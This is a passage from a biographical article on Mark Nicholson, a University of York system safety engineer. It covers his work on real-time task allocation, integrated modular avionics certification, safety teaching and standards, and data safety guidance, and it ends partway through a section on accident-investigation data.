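# Mark Nicholson: career and work in system safety at the University of York

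## Education and research on real-time computers and avionics, 1991 to 2005

Mark Nicholson is a system safety engineer and Reader (a senior academic rank in British universities) at the University of York, where he has worked in the Department of Computer Science since 1991. He first researched the timing of computers that control machinery, and then aircraft electronics. He has taught since 1998, and his later work includes the use of machine learning in aviation. His papers are listed in the computer science bibliography dblp under *Mark Nicholson 0001*, separately from those of a namesake at Northumbria University.

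System safety engineering means finding the ways a whole system can cause harm and controlling them throughout the system's life. It deals with safety-critical systems, whose failure could kill or injure people, such as flight controls or railway signals. Engineers in the field base their work on hazards, which are states of a system that could lead to an accident but do not always do so. For example, an aircraft with a false airspeed reading is in a hazardous state even if the crew notice the error and land normally.

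Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a required property, such as safety. A safe system lacks assurance if nobody can show that it is safe. The usual way to show this is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The argument has to explain why each piece of evidence supports its claim, because untrustworthy or inappropriate evidence can lead to false assurance, as Jaradat and Punnekkat point out in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*. For a computer that controls an engine or a brake, the evidence must include proof that it always responds in time. Nicholson's doctoral research dealt with that problem.

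### Degrees and doctorate

Nicholson's first degree, at York, was in economics and statistics. According to the University of York's *Dr Mark Nicholson* page, he then took an MSc in operations research at Southampton and a DPhil (doctorate) at York on the allocation of tasks in hard real-time systems. Operations research uses mathematics to choose among many possible arrangements, such as delivery routes or factory schedules, and his doctoral problem was of the same kind. He worked on it as a Research Associate from 1991 to 1997.

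The University of York's *Degrees by Research* list includes Nicholson's thesis, *Selecting a topology for safety-critical real-time control systems*, under 1998. The staff page describes the doctorate by its starting point, where to put the software, while the thesis title concerns how to arrange the hardware. His papers from those years also moved from software placement towards hardware arrangement. The list does not include supervisors, and his is unconfirmed. His most frequent co-author at the time was Alan Burns, a York specialist in real-time systems.

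### Placing tasks on processors

In a hard real-time computer system, an answer that misses its deadline counts as a failure. The software consists of tasks, which are pieces of program that run repeatedly, each with a period and a deadline. When several processors share the work, engineers must decide which processor runs each task. Each of T tasks can go on any of P processors, so there are P^T possible placements. Ten tasks on three processors give 3^10, or 59,049, placements, and a program can check them all. Forty-two tasks on eight processors give about 8.5 × 10^37, far too many to check exhaustively. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method always finds the best answer without the work growing explosively as the problem grows.

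*Allocating Hard Real Time Tasks* (Tindell, Burns and Wellings, 1992), published just before Nicholson's first papers, set out the approach that York's work on the problem started from. Many designers had placed the tasks first and checked the deadlines afterwards, but the two steps interact. Moving a task onto a processor increases that processor's load, but it may also take a message off the network and so give other messages more time. Rules of thumb run into the same difficulty. One rule puts communicating tasks on the same processor, another moves tasks away from an overloaded processor, and the designer has to foresee every case in which the two conflict.

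Tindell and colleagues used simulated annealing instead, a search method named after the slow cooling of metal. The program starts from a random placement and computes a score for it, the energy, where a high energy means a bad placement. It then tries a neighbouring placement, either by moving one task or by swapping two. If the energy is no higher, the program keeps the change. If the energy is higher, the program may still keep it, with probability

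exp(−increase in energy ÷ temperature).

The temperature is a number that the program lowers in steps, usually multiplying it by a factor between 0.95 and 0.99. Early in the run the program accepts almost any change, and by the end it accepts only improvements. It accepts some bad changes because a search that took only improvements would stop at the first placement that no single change could improve, even if a much better one existed.

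In the 1992 paper's 42-task example, the starting temperature was 65,536 and the first random placement had an energy of 447,618. Moving one task raised the energy by 3,002, a change with a 0.96 chance of acceptance. Swapping two other tasks then raised it by 39,986, with a 0.54 chance of acceptance. At a temperature of 1,000, the same swap would have practically no chance of being accepted.

Four things add to the energy: copies of the same task on one processor, memory use beyond a processor's capacity, the time by which tasks overrun their deadlines, and network traffic. Copies need separate processors because designers duplicate a task so that one copy survives if a processor fails. Any of the first three problems makes a placement unusable, but the energy still rises with the size of the problem, so the search can distinguish placements that are almost usable from those that are far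 from it. Traffic ranks the usable placements. Because light traffic could otherwise outweigh a missed deadline, the program always accepts a move from an unusable placement to a usable one, even when the energy rises.

Tindell and colleagues tested the method on a problem with nine tasks and five processors. They checked every possible placement and found that annealing had reached the optimum. It also found the best placement in a larger problem that they had built to have a known answer. They acknowledged that success on a small problem does not guarantee success on large ones, where the optimum is usually unknown.

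### A worked example

The deadline term distinguishes this from an ordinary packing problem. Suppose three tasks share one processor. Their priorities are fixed, tasks with shorter deadlines have higher priority, and a higher-priority task interrupts any lower-priority one. All times are in milliseconds.

| Task | Run time | Period | Deadline | Worst response, all on one processor | Worst response, C on a second processor |
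|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 20 | 15 | 19 | 3 |

The worst case comes when all three tasks become ready at the same instant. A runs until 2. B starts, gives way to A at 5, and finishes at 8. C then has the processor for 2 ms, until A and B both fall due again at 10 and between them occupy it until 18. C finishes at 19, which is 4 ms late. The same result comes from the equation

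R = 3 + ⌈R/5⌉ × 2 + ⌈R/10⌉ × 4,

in which R is C's response time and the brackets mean rounding up. Starting from R = 3, repeated substitution gives 9, 11, 17 and 19, and then 19 again.

C is late even though the three tasks together need only 95% of the processor's time. A placement that makes good use of the hardware can therefore still be unsafe. The 1992 paper used a simpler test, which counts every run of A and B that can begin before C's deadline. There are three runs of A and two of B, so the total is 3 + 6 + 8 = 17 ms against a limit of 15 ms, and the 2 ms excess is included in the energy. A set of tasks that passes this test is certain to meet its deadlines. A set that fails might still meet them, but here the timeline confirms that C is late.

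Moving C to a second processor lets all three tasks meet their deadlines. There are eight ways to place three tasks on two processors, and the six that do not put all three on the same processor meet every deadline. The choice among those six depends on other factors, such as which tasks send each other messages.

### Nicholson's papers of 1993 to 1997

The calculation above takes the network and each task's run time as given. Nicholson's two co-written papers of 1993 each dealt with one of these. *Allocating and Scheduling Hard Real-Time Tasks on a Point-To-Point Distributed System* (Burns, Nicholson and colleagues, 1993) extended the placement problem to a network in which each link joins two processors. In the 1992 design, all the processors shared one broadcast bus, so the distance between two tasks made no difference. On a point-to-point network, a message may have to pass through other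 processors, and a placement that suits every processor can still overload a link.

Burns (2013), in *Publications (2013)*, lists the other 1993 paper, *Pipelined Processors and Worst Case Execution Times*, as joint work with N. Zhang and Nicholson. A pipelined processor begins one instruction before it has finished the last, so the time an instruction takes depends on the instructions around it. Adding up the full time of each instruction ignores this overlap and can greatly overstate a task's run time. In the example, if a closer analysis reduced the bound on B from 4 ms to 3 ms, C's worst response would fall from 19 ms to 10 ms, and one processor would be enough for all three tasks. Underestimating the run time would be worse, since it would hide a missed deadline.

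In 1996 Nicholson and Divya Prasad published *Design Synthesis Using Adaptive Search Techniques and Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*. Simulated annealing is an adaptive search method. Multi-criteria decision analysis compares options with different strengths, such as a cheap design and a more expensive one that survives more faults. The two fit together because annealing needs a single score, and someone has to decide how much each quality counts towards it. Tindell and colleagues had set their weights by rules of thumb and reported that the algorithm was not very sensitive to them. That is reassuring when the main task is to avoid unusable placements, but less so when many designs are usable and the weights decide which one is chosen. Prasad's 1998 York thesis was on decision analysis in the integration of dependable systems, which suggests how the two may have divided the work.

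Nicholson and Burns followed this with two departmental reports in 1997, *Structuring Architectural Topologies for Real-Time Safety-Critical Systems* and *Emergence of an Architectural Topology for Safety-Critical Real-Time Systems*. A topology is the pattern of links between processors. The 1992 method took the hardware as given, although the 1992 paper had mentioned the possibility of choosing between architectures during the search. The topology affects safety as well as speed. If three processors are connected in a line, the loss of the middle one cuts the other two off from each other, whereas in a ring they can still communicate. A designer who must place tasks on hardware that does not yet exist therefore has to make two linked choices, where to place the tasks and which topology to use. Nicholson took the title of his thesis from the second.

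Work on placement continued at York after Nicholson had moved on. Emberson (2009), in *Searching For Flexible Solutions To Task Allocation Problems*, looked for placements that could accommodate later upgrades with few or no changes. He linked the need for them to a trend in cars and aircraft towards standard hardware and interfaces, which let engineers decide later in the design which computer runs which software, and change that decision more easily.

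### Integrated modular avionics

In aircraft electronics, this trend took the form of integrated modular avionics (IMA), in which many functions share common computers. The older federated arrangement gives each function its own computer, which duplicates a great deal of hardware. But it has safety advantages, because faults tend to stay inside the computer where they arise, and the makers of each computer can get it approved more or less independently of the rest.

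When applications share a computer, a fault in one can disrupt another. A faulty navigation program, for example, could overwrite a braking program's memory or use up its processor time. The main defence is partitioning, which keeps the applications from interfering with one another. *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics* describes partitioning mathematically, in connection with ARINC 653, a standard for the interface between avionics applications and the operating system. Partitioning does not protect an application if its processor fails, and a defect in the operating system can affect every application that runs on it.

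Modules are also hard to certify, or formally approve for use, because the danger of a failure depends on what the module is used for. A late message may be harmless to cabin lighting but disastrous for flight control, and the maker of a general-purpose module may not know which it will serve. Traditional safety cases avoid this problem by covering one system in one fixed configuration. Bate and Kelly argued in *Architectural considerations in the certification of modular systems* that this cancels the benefit of modules, because every current and future configuration would need its own safety case.

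Nicholson was working on the problem with York colleagues by 2000. *Generating and maintaining a Safety Argument for Integrated Modular Systems* (Nicholson, Conmy and colleagues, 2000) examined the kinds of upgrade such a system may undergo and proposed a method for assessing the impact of each. It also presented a baseline safety case that separates the evidence belonging to different parties, so that a change affects as little of the argument as possible. This makes incremental certification easier because developers can get a change approved without reopening the whole case.

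For that to work, the parties need to know exactly what each component requires of the others. *Safety Assurance Contracts for Integrated Modular Avionics* (Conmy, Nicholson and McDermid, 2004), a paper for a 2003 workshop in Canberra, proposed contracts between components. Analysts first consider each component in the context of the overall design and obtain its derived safety requirements, which state what it must do for the whole system to be safe. They next examine how the component, whether hardware, software or both, meets those requirements. Finally, they write a contract that captures the rely and guarantee conditions between the component and any other that relies on it. After a change, the component must still behave as the contract specifies.

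For example, a braking application might need a fresh wheel-speed reading every 10 ms. The operating system can guarantee this only if every application keeps within its allotted time. The contract states both the guarantee and the condition. A supplier who later replaces the operating system has to show that the new version gives the same guarantee on the same condition. If it does, the analysis of the brakes still holds, but if the new version can supply a reading only every 12 ms, the engineers know which part of the safety case to reopen.

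Conmy and colleagues start from the overall design and only then divide the requirements among the parts. This order answers an obvious objection to modular certification, that safety belongs to the whole system and nobody can establish it one part at a time. A harder objection is that a contract may be incomplete, because it covers only the behaviour that the analysts thought to include. If the brakes also depend on the order in which readings arrive, and nobody wrote that down, a new operating system can meet the contract and still introduce a hazard.

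Nicholson's two 2005 papers were about systems that change their own configuration. If a processor fails, an IMA system could move its functions to a working one. According to Audsley and Burke (2010), in *Distributed Fault-Tolerant Avionic Systems*, the aim is to keep more functions available after a fault than a fixed, federated system can. Reconfiguration also means solving the placement problem again in flight. In the worked example, if the second processor fails and C returns to the first, C misses its deadline again. The system has to detect the fault and have a safe configuration to switch to.

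Nicholson was the sole author of *Health Monitoring for Reconfigurable Integrated Control Systems*, which deals with detecting faults in these systems. According to Tech Briefs, the ARINC 653 health monitoring service starts when an application reports an error or when the operating system or hardware detects a fault. In a system that can reconfigure itself, the monitor is also safety-critical, because a missed fault leaves a function on a failing computer and a false alarm can cause a function to be moved unnecessarily.

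Graham Jolliffe and Nicholson wrote the other 2005 paper, *Exploring the Possibilities Towards a Preliminary Safety Case for IMA Blueprints*. Blueprints are stored descriptions of an IMA system's software, its hardware and the ways the software may run on the hardware. A preliminary safety case sets out the safety argument before most of the evidence exists, so that designers know what they will have to demonstrate. For a blueprint, they must show that every configuration it permits is safe, including those the aircraft would adopt only after a failure. A blueprint for the three tasks above would have to rule out any configuration that put C back on the same processor as A and B.

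## Teaching, professional service and the study of safety practice, from 1998

Nicholson did most of his avionics work in a post that combined research with teaching. According to the University of York, he became a Research and Teaching Fellow in 1998 and a Senior Research and Teaching Fellow in 2012. He also holds York's postgraduate certificate in academic practice, a qualification for university teachers. He was later a Senior Lecturer, though the date of that appointment is unconfirmed. Everand's *Mark Nicholson*, an undated author note, gives him this title and lists him in the core team of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP), which began in 2018, so the note dates from that year or later. It also credits him with 25 years of research and teaching in system safety, which would date it to about 2023 if counted from 1998. He has since become a Reader.

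### The High Integrity Systems Engineering group

Nicholson belongs to York's High Integrity Systems Engineering (HISE) group, which studies safety-critical systems. John McDermid, who came to York in 1987, heads the group. Tim Kelly worked at York from 1998 to 2019, when he left to become a Church of England curate. He developed the Goal Structuring Notation, in which engineers draw a safety argument as a diagram, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. In a 2020 interview in *Safety Systems*, the newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), Kelly said the notation had helped people see the strengths and weaknesses of their own arguments.

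The group also produced the "4+1" principles for safety-critical software. Under the first, developers define safety requirements that address the ways the software could contribute to hazards. In the earlier braking example, one such requirement might be that the program never acts on a wheel-speed reading more than 10 ms old. Under the next three, developers preserve the intent of those requirements as they divide up the design, show that the software meets them, and control any hazardous behaviour that the design itself introduces. The "+1" is that confidence should be greater where the software contributes more to the risk.

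The University of York's *Standardisation and Practice in Safety Critical Systems Engineering* describes how this work influenced industry. McDermid was lead author of a UK defence standard based on the principles, and Kelly joined a British committee to draft guidance on safety cases for ISO 26262, the international standard for car electronics. The document credits the underlying research to six staff members, who do not include Nicholson.

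His publications with these colleagues are on other subjects. He and McDermid co-authored the paper on safety contracts described above. He published *The Ethics of Acceptable Safety* with Kelly, Ibrahim Habli and three others in 2015, according to the SCSC's publication list. He has also written papers with Richard Hawkins, Rob Alexander and Matt Osborne, who are all on the University of York's list of HISE members with him. Oleg Lisagor and David Pumfrey are on the same list, but no other tie between them and Nicholson is documented.

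### The master's programme and courses for industry

York has taught a master's degree in safety-critical systems engineering since 1995. Nicholson became its co-ordinator in 2004, according to the biography accompanying his talk for the club, *Topics in Dataware Safety* (Nicholson, 2012). By 2012 he had also taught more than 200 courses to companies around the world, or about 14 a year if he taught them all after 1998.

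His staff page gives part of his teaching timetable for November 2012 to June 2013: five days for Airbus, 16 days in four blocks for BAE and one day on a railway master's course in Birmingham. He was also developing two master's programmes, one on system safety with automotive applications and one on railway safety in China. Whether either enrolled students is unconfirmed.

A team at York taught the industry courses. From August 2013 to the end of 2020, the team taught 666 people from 111 organisations in 12 countries. It also trained 300 staff at NHS Digital, which ran information systems for the health service in England, and 100 at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover.

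Students can begin with a certificate or diploma and move up to the master's. The University of York's 2024–25 specification, *Postgraduate Diploma Safety Critical Systems Engineering*, lists four core modules for the certificate: Foundations of System Safety Engineering, Hazard and Risk Assessment, System Safety Assessment, and Safety Case Development and Review. Their titles follow the order of work on a real project, in which engineers find the hazards, judge how serious they are, check whether the design controls them, and then set out the argument that it does. The diploma adds a critical evaluation of a chosen topic, and master's students carry out an individual research project.

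Most of the part-time students have full-time jobs in industries such as railways, nuclear power and aerospace, so teaching comes in intensive blocks. The University of York's *MSc Safety Critical Systems Engineering* describes lectures and seminars in York, case studies in groups of six to eight, and assessments that students complete at home afterwards. Employers usually pay for the course. The British armed forces require it for some senior safety posts, and many of the students they send have no first degree.

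The optional modules have changed with technology. According to the University of York's *Summary of Changes*, the department withdrew its separate security module for 2021–22 and made the material one of two tracks in a module on advanced topics. The other track covered robotics and autonomous systems.

Nicholson no longer runs the programme. The course page for 2025/26 names Hawkins as course leader, and the University of York's list of departmental roles assigns the industry courses to Lisagor. The date of the handover is unconfirmed.

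### Aircraft standards

In December 2012, Nicholson was the only academic member of Working Group 63 of EUROCAE, a European body that develops standards for civil aviation. The group is a standing committee that prepares updates to guidance for aircraft engineers, including the Aerospace Recommended Practices ARP 4754 and ARP 4761. What he contributed to the texts is unconfirmed.

ARP 4754 covers the development of aircraft and their systems. It is formally a recommendation, but regulators accept it as a way for a manufacturer to show that a design complies with their rules. *Understanding safety engineering practice* (Osborne, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2010 edition, ARP 4754A, as a V-shaped process. Developers work down from the whole aircraft to its systems and then to individual items of hardware and software, then work back up, checking each level against its requirements.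 They carry out safety analysis alongside the design throughout. Systems whose failure would have worse consequences are given a higher design assurance level, which requires more rigorous development, so software that controls the flaps needs far more checking than software that controls the reading lights.

ARP 4761 covers the methods of analysis. Engineers first consider what would happen if each function of the aircraft, such as braking, were lost or went wrong. They then test proposed designs against the resulting safety requirements, and later confirm that the finished system meets them. They also look for common causes, single events that could defeat several supposedly independent safeguards.

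A simplified calculation shows why common causes matter. Suppose an aircraft has two brake channels, and each fails once in 100,000 flight hours. If the channels are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is below regulators' limit of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures. But if both channels depend on a power supply that fails once in ten million hours, the chance of losing both is at least 10⁻⁷, a hundred times too high. A shared computer in integrated modular avionics can also be a common cause.

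### The Safety-Critical Systems Club

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) is a UK professional network, founded in 1991, for people who work on system safety. It runs seminars, an annual symposium and working groups, one of which writes guidance on the safety of data. The club has close ties with York. Kelly was its managing director from 2016 to 2019, and Graham Jolliffe, Nicholson's co-author on the 2005 blueprints paper, chaired its steering group from 2014 to 2019.

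Nicholson became the club's University of York Coordinator in 2019 and still held the post in February 2022, according to the newsletter issue that opens with McDermid's *Safe, Ethical & Sustainable* (2022). He was on the steering group in 2020 and 2022. He also led the closing discussion at a club seminar on safety culture, where one conclusion was to be wary of measuring safety culture numerically.

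With Mike Parsons, who succeeded Kelly as managing director, Nicholson edited three volumes of symposium papers: *Assuring Safe Autonomy* (2020), *Systems and Covid-19* (2021) and *Safer Systems: The Next 30 Years* (2022). The 2021 volume covers much more than the pandemic, including railway crossings, safety culture and the future of safety cases. In one of its papers, Osborne, Nicholson and Hawkins proposed a model of how engineers should ideally assure the safety of software. Two later studies were about how far education and practice fall short of such ideals.

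### The audit of safety skills and courses

The first study concerned people's skills. In October 2023 the Royal Society for Arts, Manufactures and Commerce (RSA) and Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, published *Skills needed for the safe adoption of emerging technologies in engineering*. The report includes an audit by Osborne and Nicholson as an appendix, which they also issued separately as a discussion paper.

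In *Skills for Assuring the Safe Adoption of Emerging Technology*, Osborne and Nicholson reviewed government and company white papers, academic articles, reports from professional bodies and training providers' prospectuses. They read 42 documents and found relevant information in only 20. Most of the literature described problems without offering practical steps. The competence frameworks that safety-critical industries use to decide whether staff are qualified did not cover machine learning or robotics.

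For the survey of courses, they searched university prospectuses in the UK, Europe and North America for teaching that went beyond basic awareness of the safety of technologies such as robotics and autonomous systems. They found it at two universities. At Hertfordshire, health and safety and risk assessment made up one-seventh of one module in a robotics degree, and it was unclear whether students had to take it. York had a ten-credit module on the safety assurance of robots and autonomous systems that use machine learning, and planned to double its size. But York's postgraduate safety course could take only 20 students a year.

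The finding needs some caution because the two men worked at York, the AAIP funded their paper, and they concluded that York led the field and needed more capacity. They also did not state how many prospectuses they had searched or how they had chosen them. A prospectus can leave out safety teaching within a general engineering module, so the search shows that universities rarely advertised such courses but does not establish that they rarely taught the subject.

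Their other evidence came from industry. The AAIP had asked its demonstration projects, which were trying out ways to assure autonomous systems, to report every quarter on the knowledge, skills and behaviours their work required. Most could not, even with help. Universities have little to base a course on if developers cannot say what their staff need to know.

Osborne and Nicholson also cited an estimate that skills have a half-life of about five years, and technical skills only two and a half. At that rate, a technical skill would lose three-quarters of its value in five years. They asked whether engineers should have to renew professional titles such as Chartered Engineer every five years. But the estimate is for skills in general, and it fits poorly with their own remark that the core techniques of safety engineering had not changed significantly in 20 years. Their case for renewal is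 stronger for engineers who move into machine learning than for those who keep working on conventional systems.

They made five recommendations, addressed jointly to funders, developers, regulators and educators:

- make organisations more aware of the training that safe adoption requires;
- fund more research on competence frameworks;
- update the existing frameworks and professional qualifications;
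- create more places on courses;
- pay for training in both technical skills and broader ones such as critical thinking.

They also sketched a general framework that links an organisation's tasks to the competencies its staff need, but said that it still needed validation.

The RSA drew on a wider range of evidence, including employment data, interviews, focus groups and workshops with industry experts. It recommended teaching the safety side of digital and technical skills in schools and making professional training more flexible, for example through short intensive courses. It also said employers were responsible for developing safety skills, and called for stronger incentives for training. The audit gave more attention to the shortage of university places and the state of professional qualifications.

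### Safety practice as desired, as required and as observed

The second study examined what safety engineers do at work. Osborne developed the method and wrote the first draft of the 2024 paper in *Safety Science*. Nicholson and Hawkins supervised the work and reviewed the text, and Alexander also reviewed it. They started from the premise that organisations keep trying to improve safety engineering without first finding out what is wrong with it. A checklist, for example, helps when engineers skip steps in a good procedure, but not when the procedure itself is wrong.

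Osborne and colleagues distinguish three forms of practice. Practice as desired is the set of safety objectives for a project. Practice as required is the set of processes that its engineers are supposed to follow, whether from published standards such as ARP 4754A or from a company's internal procedures. Practice as observed is what the engineers actually do.

The method has ten steps. In the first four, an analyst builds separate models of the desired practice, the published standard, the company's procedures and the observed work. The other six steps each compare one pair of models. The analyst marks each point of comparison green for full agreement, amber for partial agreement or red for none, then interviews staff about the reasons for any differences.

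An ordinary audit makes only one of these comparisons, between the work and the written procedure. If engineers started writing software safety requirements before the requirements for the surrounding hardware were final, and the procedure put the hardware first, an audit would record a breach. Comparing the work directly with the project's objectives might show that the engineers had found a sensible alternative to an impractical rule, or that they had introduced a new risk.

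Each model is a diagram of activities. For every activity, the analyst records the inputs, outputs, resources, methods, controls and timing. The diagram also shows documents that a standard mentions without saying which activity produces them. Readers can easily miss these gaps in a long text because they tend to assume that somebody will write the document.

The worked example concerned safety-critical software for a British military aircraft. The project had chosen the 4+1 principles as its desired practice, and the researchers turned the first principle into seven checkable criteria. These included a clear description of the software, a list of the system hazards it could contribute to, and safety requirements for each contribution. The researchers then compared ARP 4754A with the criteria.

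They judged that the standard fully met only one of the seven, a description of the environment in which the system would operate. No single document it required contained a clear description of the software. Eight documents might reasonably have contained part of one, but for some of these the standard specified no activity to produce them. It discussed candidate designs but did not specify who would approve the final one, or when. It also did not clearly link hazards to safety requirements.

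Osborne and colleagues did not conclude from this that aircraft built to ARP 4754A are unsafe. A standard may reasonably leave such details to each company, and only the later steps of the method can show whether companies fill the gaps. Vocabulary may also explain part of the result, because ARP 4754A is built around failure conditions (the effects on the aircraft when a function fails), and a list of these largely serves as a list of hazards. The choice of the 4+1 principles as the benchmark also matters, because they came from the researchers' own group and Hawkins had helped to write them.

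The paper's main limit is that it reports little of its method. It gives results for only one of six comparisons, on one principle, and details only one criterion. It provides a way to investigate safety practice and identifies some possible faults in one standard, but it includes no sample of engineers or observations of their work, so there is no evidence yet of how they deal with those faults. The researchers said that they had applied the remaining steps with practitioners and would publish the results later. Observation is also slow and expensive. If researchers rely on interviews instead, they learn only what engineers are willing to disclose, and companies may withhold their internal procedures for commercial or security reasons.

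## Data as a cause of accidents, 2012 to 2026

On 4 December 2012, Nicholson spoke at an SCSC seminar in London called "How to Stop Data Causing Harm". Its announced subject was safety problems arising from data that systems contain or use (Dale, 2012, *SCSC seminar*). In his abstract, Nicholson argued that engineers should consider data on the same level as hardware and software, and called it "dataware" to make the point. He reasoned that systems held more data than before and relied on it more, both to provide services and to keep people safe.

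He presented this as a concern of the whole HISE group, which had worked on such problems for several years. In the talk, he used "war stories" to cover design with data, the interfaces in a chain of data suppliers, and the use of data in operation. By then he had supervised several master's projects on the subject, done by engineers from industry. He had also tried to influence practice in medicine, shipping and civil aviation, but how far he succeeded is unconfirmed.

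### Why software assurance can miss data

Engineers usually check a program, get it approved and then leave it unchanged until the next version, but the data it uses may change much more often. Airlines load a new navigation database every 28 days into software that may stay the same for years, and tests with one database do not show that the next one is correct.

Alastair Faulkner, a consultant engineer who later wrote a book with Nicholson, surveyed industry for his 2004 doctoral thesis, *Data integrity*. He found that developers often produced data quite separately from the rest of the system, and that the data's supply chain could include several unconnected organisations. Any of them can introduce an error, and there may be nobody overseeing the whole chain.

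Data may end up in a system that its maker never considered. *Chronic unease* (2020), a University of York blog post by Faulkner and Nicholson, describes how data can pass unchecked between systems or organisations, perhaps without the designer's knowledge. Data that is good enough for one use can be dangerous in another. A tide table accurate to half a metre may suit a walker on a beach, but not the captain of a ship with 30 cm of water under the keel.

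Many standards treat data and software alike, although their properties can be very different, according to the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2017). Even when data controls a system's behaviour, as software does, assuring it in the same way may not be enough. For example, tests can show that a program handles a runway's coordinates correctly, but someone has to compare the coordinates with the runway to find out whether they are right.

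### Accidents involving data

The 2017 guidance opens with an accident of this kind. On 4 March 2015, a Turkish Airlines Airbus A330 landed at Kathmandu after abandoning its first approach. It touched down left of the runway's centre line, with its left main wheels off the paved surface. It then ran onto soft soil, where its nose gear collapsed, and was damaged beyond repair. The Safety-Critical Systems Club attributes the misplaced landing to inaccurate and out-of-date coordinates in the navigation database.

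Nepal's investigators instead gave the probable cause as the crew's decision to continue the landing without an adequate view of the runway. Both accounts can be true, since the wrong coordinates put the aircraft in the wrong place and a crew with a clear view could have corrected the error. Aviation had had a standard for processing aeronautical data since 1998, so the accident did not happen for lack of one. The guidance itself calls aviation a notable exception to the general neglect of data.

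The 2025 edition of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's guidance lists 38 cases in which data was potentially a causal factor. They range from the loss of a Mars probe to the Battle of Agincourt. One is the 2006 crash of Comair Flight 5191 in Kentucky, which killed 49 people after the pilots tried to take off from a runway that was too short. Another occurred at the Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles, where altered scanner settings exposed more than 200 patients to about eight times the intended dose of radiation. The list shows how widely the problem occurs, but not how often data is the main cause. In the Comair case, US investigators mainly blamed the crew for not checking which runway they were on.

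### Data-Centric Safety

Faulkner and Nicholson's *Data-Centric Safety* (2020) sets out a method for managing these risks in data-centric systems, whose behaviour depends heavily on their data. Their blog post summarises the method, which treats data as a separate component of the system with its own safety requirements. The central tool is the data safety model, which describes and classifies each use and reuse of data. It combines a general nine-step process with a multi-layer hierarchy along three axes, called transformation, abstraction and product. The post does not define the axes, but they appear to describe what happens to the data, how much detail it keeps and what it becomes part of.

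Interface agreements create "soft boundaries", a term from the University of York post, which let engineers divide up the analysis and keep it in proportion to the risk. These boundaries hold only if both the supplier and the user of the data keep to the agreement, whereas the partitions in integrated modular avionics are hard boundaries that the operating system enforces.

The following hypothetical example is not from the book. A council lowers the speed limit past a new school from 60 to 30 mph. A mapping company records the limit in a map it first made for satellite navigation, where the limit was only a reminder to a driver who could also see the signs. The company sells the map to a carmaker, whose automated car uses the entry to set its speed.

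The engineers first trace the entry from the council's legal order to a number on the map and then to a command in the car. This reveals the change of use. The company issues its map on the first of each month, which was often enough when the entry was only a reminder. But if the limit changes on the second, the car may pass the school at 60 mph for about four weeks. According to the Highway Code, a car with a human driver takes 73 m to stop from 60 mph and 23 m from 30 mph.

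The carmaker and the mapping company then agree terms for each way in which the entry could be wrong:

| Possible fault | Term in the interface agreement |
|---|---|
| The entry is out of date | The company sends changes within 24 hours, and the car does not rely on a map that has gone more than two days without confirmation |
| The units differ, so that 48 km/h becomes 48 mph | Every speed carries its unit |
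| Nobody can tell where the number came from | Each entry includes its source and date |
| The company changes how it collects limits | It tells the carmaker before the change takes effect |

If analysis is in proportion to risk, the entry for a café on the same map needs none of this. The speed limit may need more, such as a comparison with the road signs read by the car's camera. The car would then obey the lower figure if the two disagreed.

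The agreement resembles the safety contracts that Nicholson and his colleagues had proposed for avionics, and it shares their weakness of covering only what the parties thought to include. Data adds another difficulty, because a supplier who publishes a map openly may not know who uses it. The carmaker then has nobody to make an agreement with, so it must check the data itself or design the car to tolerate errors. Faulkner (2020) pointed out in *Data, Data Everywhere* that data is often unverifiable and unrecorded, so even checking it may be hard.

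### The club's data safety guidance

The 2012 seminar also led to the Safety-Critical Systems Club's own guidance. A working group first met on 24 January 2013, according to the club's *Data Safety Initiative* page, and Mike Parsons chairs it. Parsons and Hampton (2014) reported in *Stopping Data causing Harm* that the document's working title referred to "managing the risks of dataware". The published title is *Data Safety Guidance*.

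The 2017 edition lists Nicholson among 59 significant contributors, including Faulkner, Kelly and McDermid, but does not describe their individual contributions. It also cites an earlier paper by Faulkner and Nicholson on assessing data-centric systems. Version 4.0 came out in three volumes in February 2026. The first volume, which contains the requirements, has no list of contributors, and whether Nicholson contributed to this version is unconfirmed.

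The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) shares Nicholson's view that data needs its own place in safety analysis and, like his work, it matches the effort to the risk. Faulkner and Nicholson's model starts with how data is used and reused, with agreements at the boundaries, whereas the guidance starts with which properties of the data a system depends on and what would happen if one were lost. It lists 24 properties, such as accuracy, timeliness and completeness. Engineers give data a safety assurance level, which determines how rigorously they must demonstrate the properties that matter.

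The "Goldilocks" property requires that there be neither too much data nor too little. It was added to the guidance after problems in real systems. In one, a faulty transmitter filled a high-speed link between several safety-critical systems with random noise. The receivers checked each message for errors, but the designers had expected errors to be occasional. Several messages a second passed the checks by chance, and the resulting behaviour could have killed someone. For example, if a check lets through one random message in 65,536, and 200,000 arrive each second, about three will pass every second.

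A footnote describes a different oversight, from a 2020 hazard study. The team had considered how the system would detect and reject bad data, but not what would happen if it kept rejecting data for a long time. Similarly, if the mapping company's service fails for a week, the car in the example will correctly reject the old map, so its designers must decide in advance what it will do instead.

Five of the guidance's six principles adapt York's 4+1 principles from software to data. The sixth, new in version 4.0, requires organisations to keep meeting the other five whenever the system or its data changes or is used for a new purpose. It would require the carmaker to review the map before using it to control speed, even if no entry had changed.

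The guidance sets 50 objectives under its six principles. For most of these, an organisation must produce a document or record to show that it has met the objective. This makes the guidance easier to audit than a general model, although a complete set of documents does not prove that the data is right. The guidance supplements existing standards, which take precedence where they set their own objectives for data. Parsons described Faulkner and Nicholson's book, by contrast, as an academic reference work that gives a broad introduction to the subject.

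### VINCY and data for accident investigators

After an accident, investigators need data they can trust, but the companies that hold it may be liable for what happened. In *VINCY* (2023), Budel, Alhabib, Nicholson and Poonam Yadav, who all worked at York, proposed a tool for this problem in public road trials of automated vehicles. A British specification published in 2021 requires organisations that run such trials to plan what data they will collect and to keep whatever an investigator might need.

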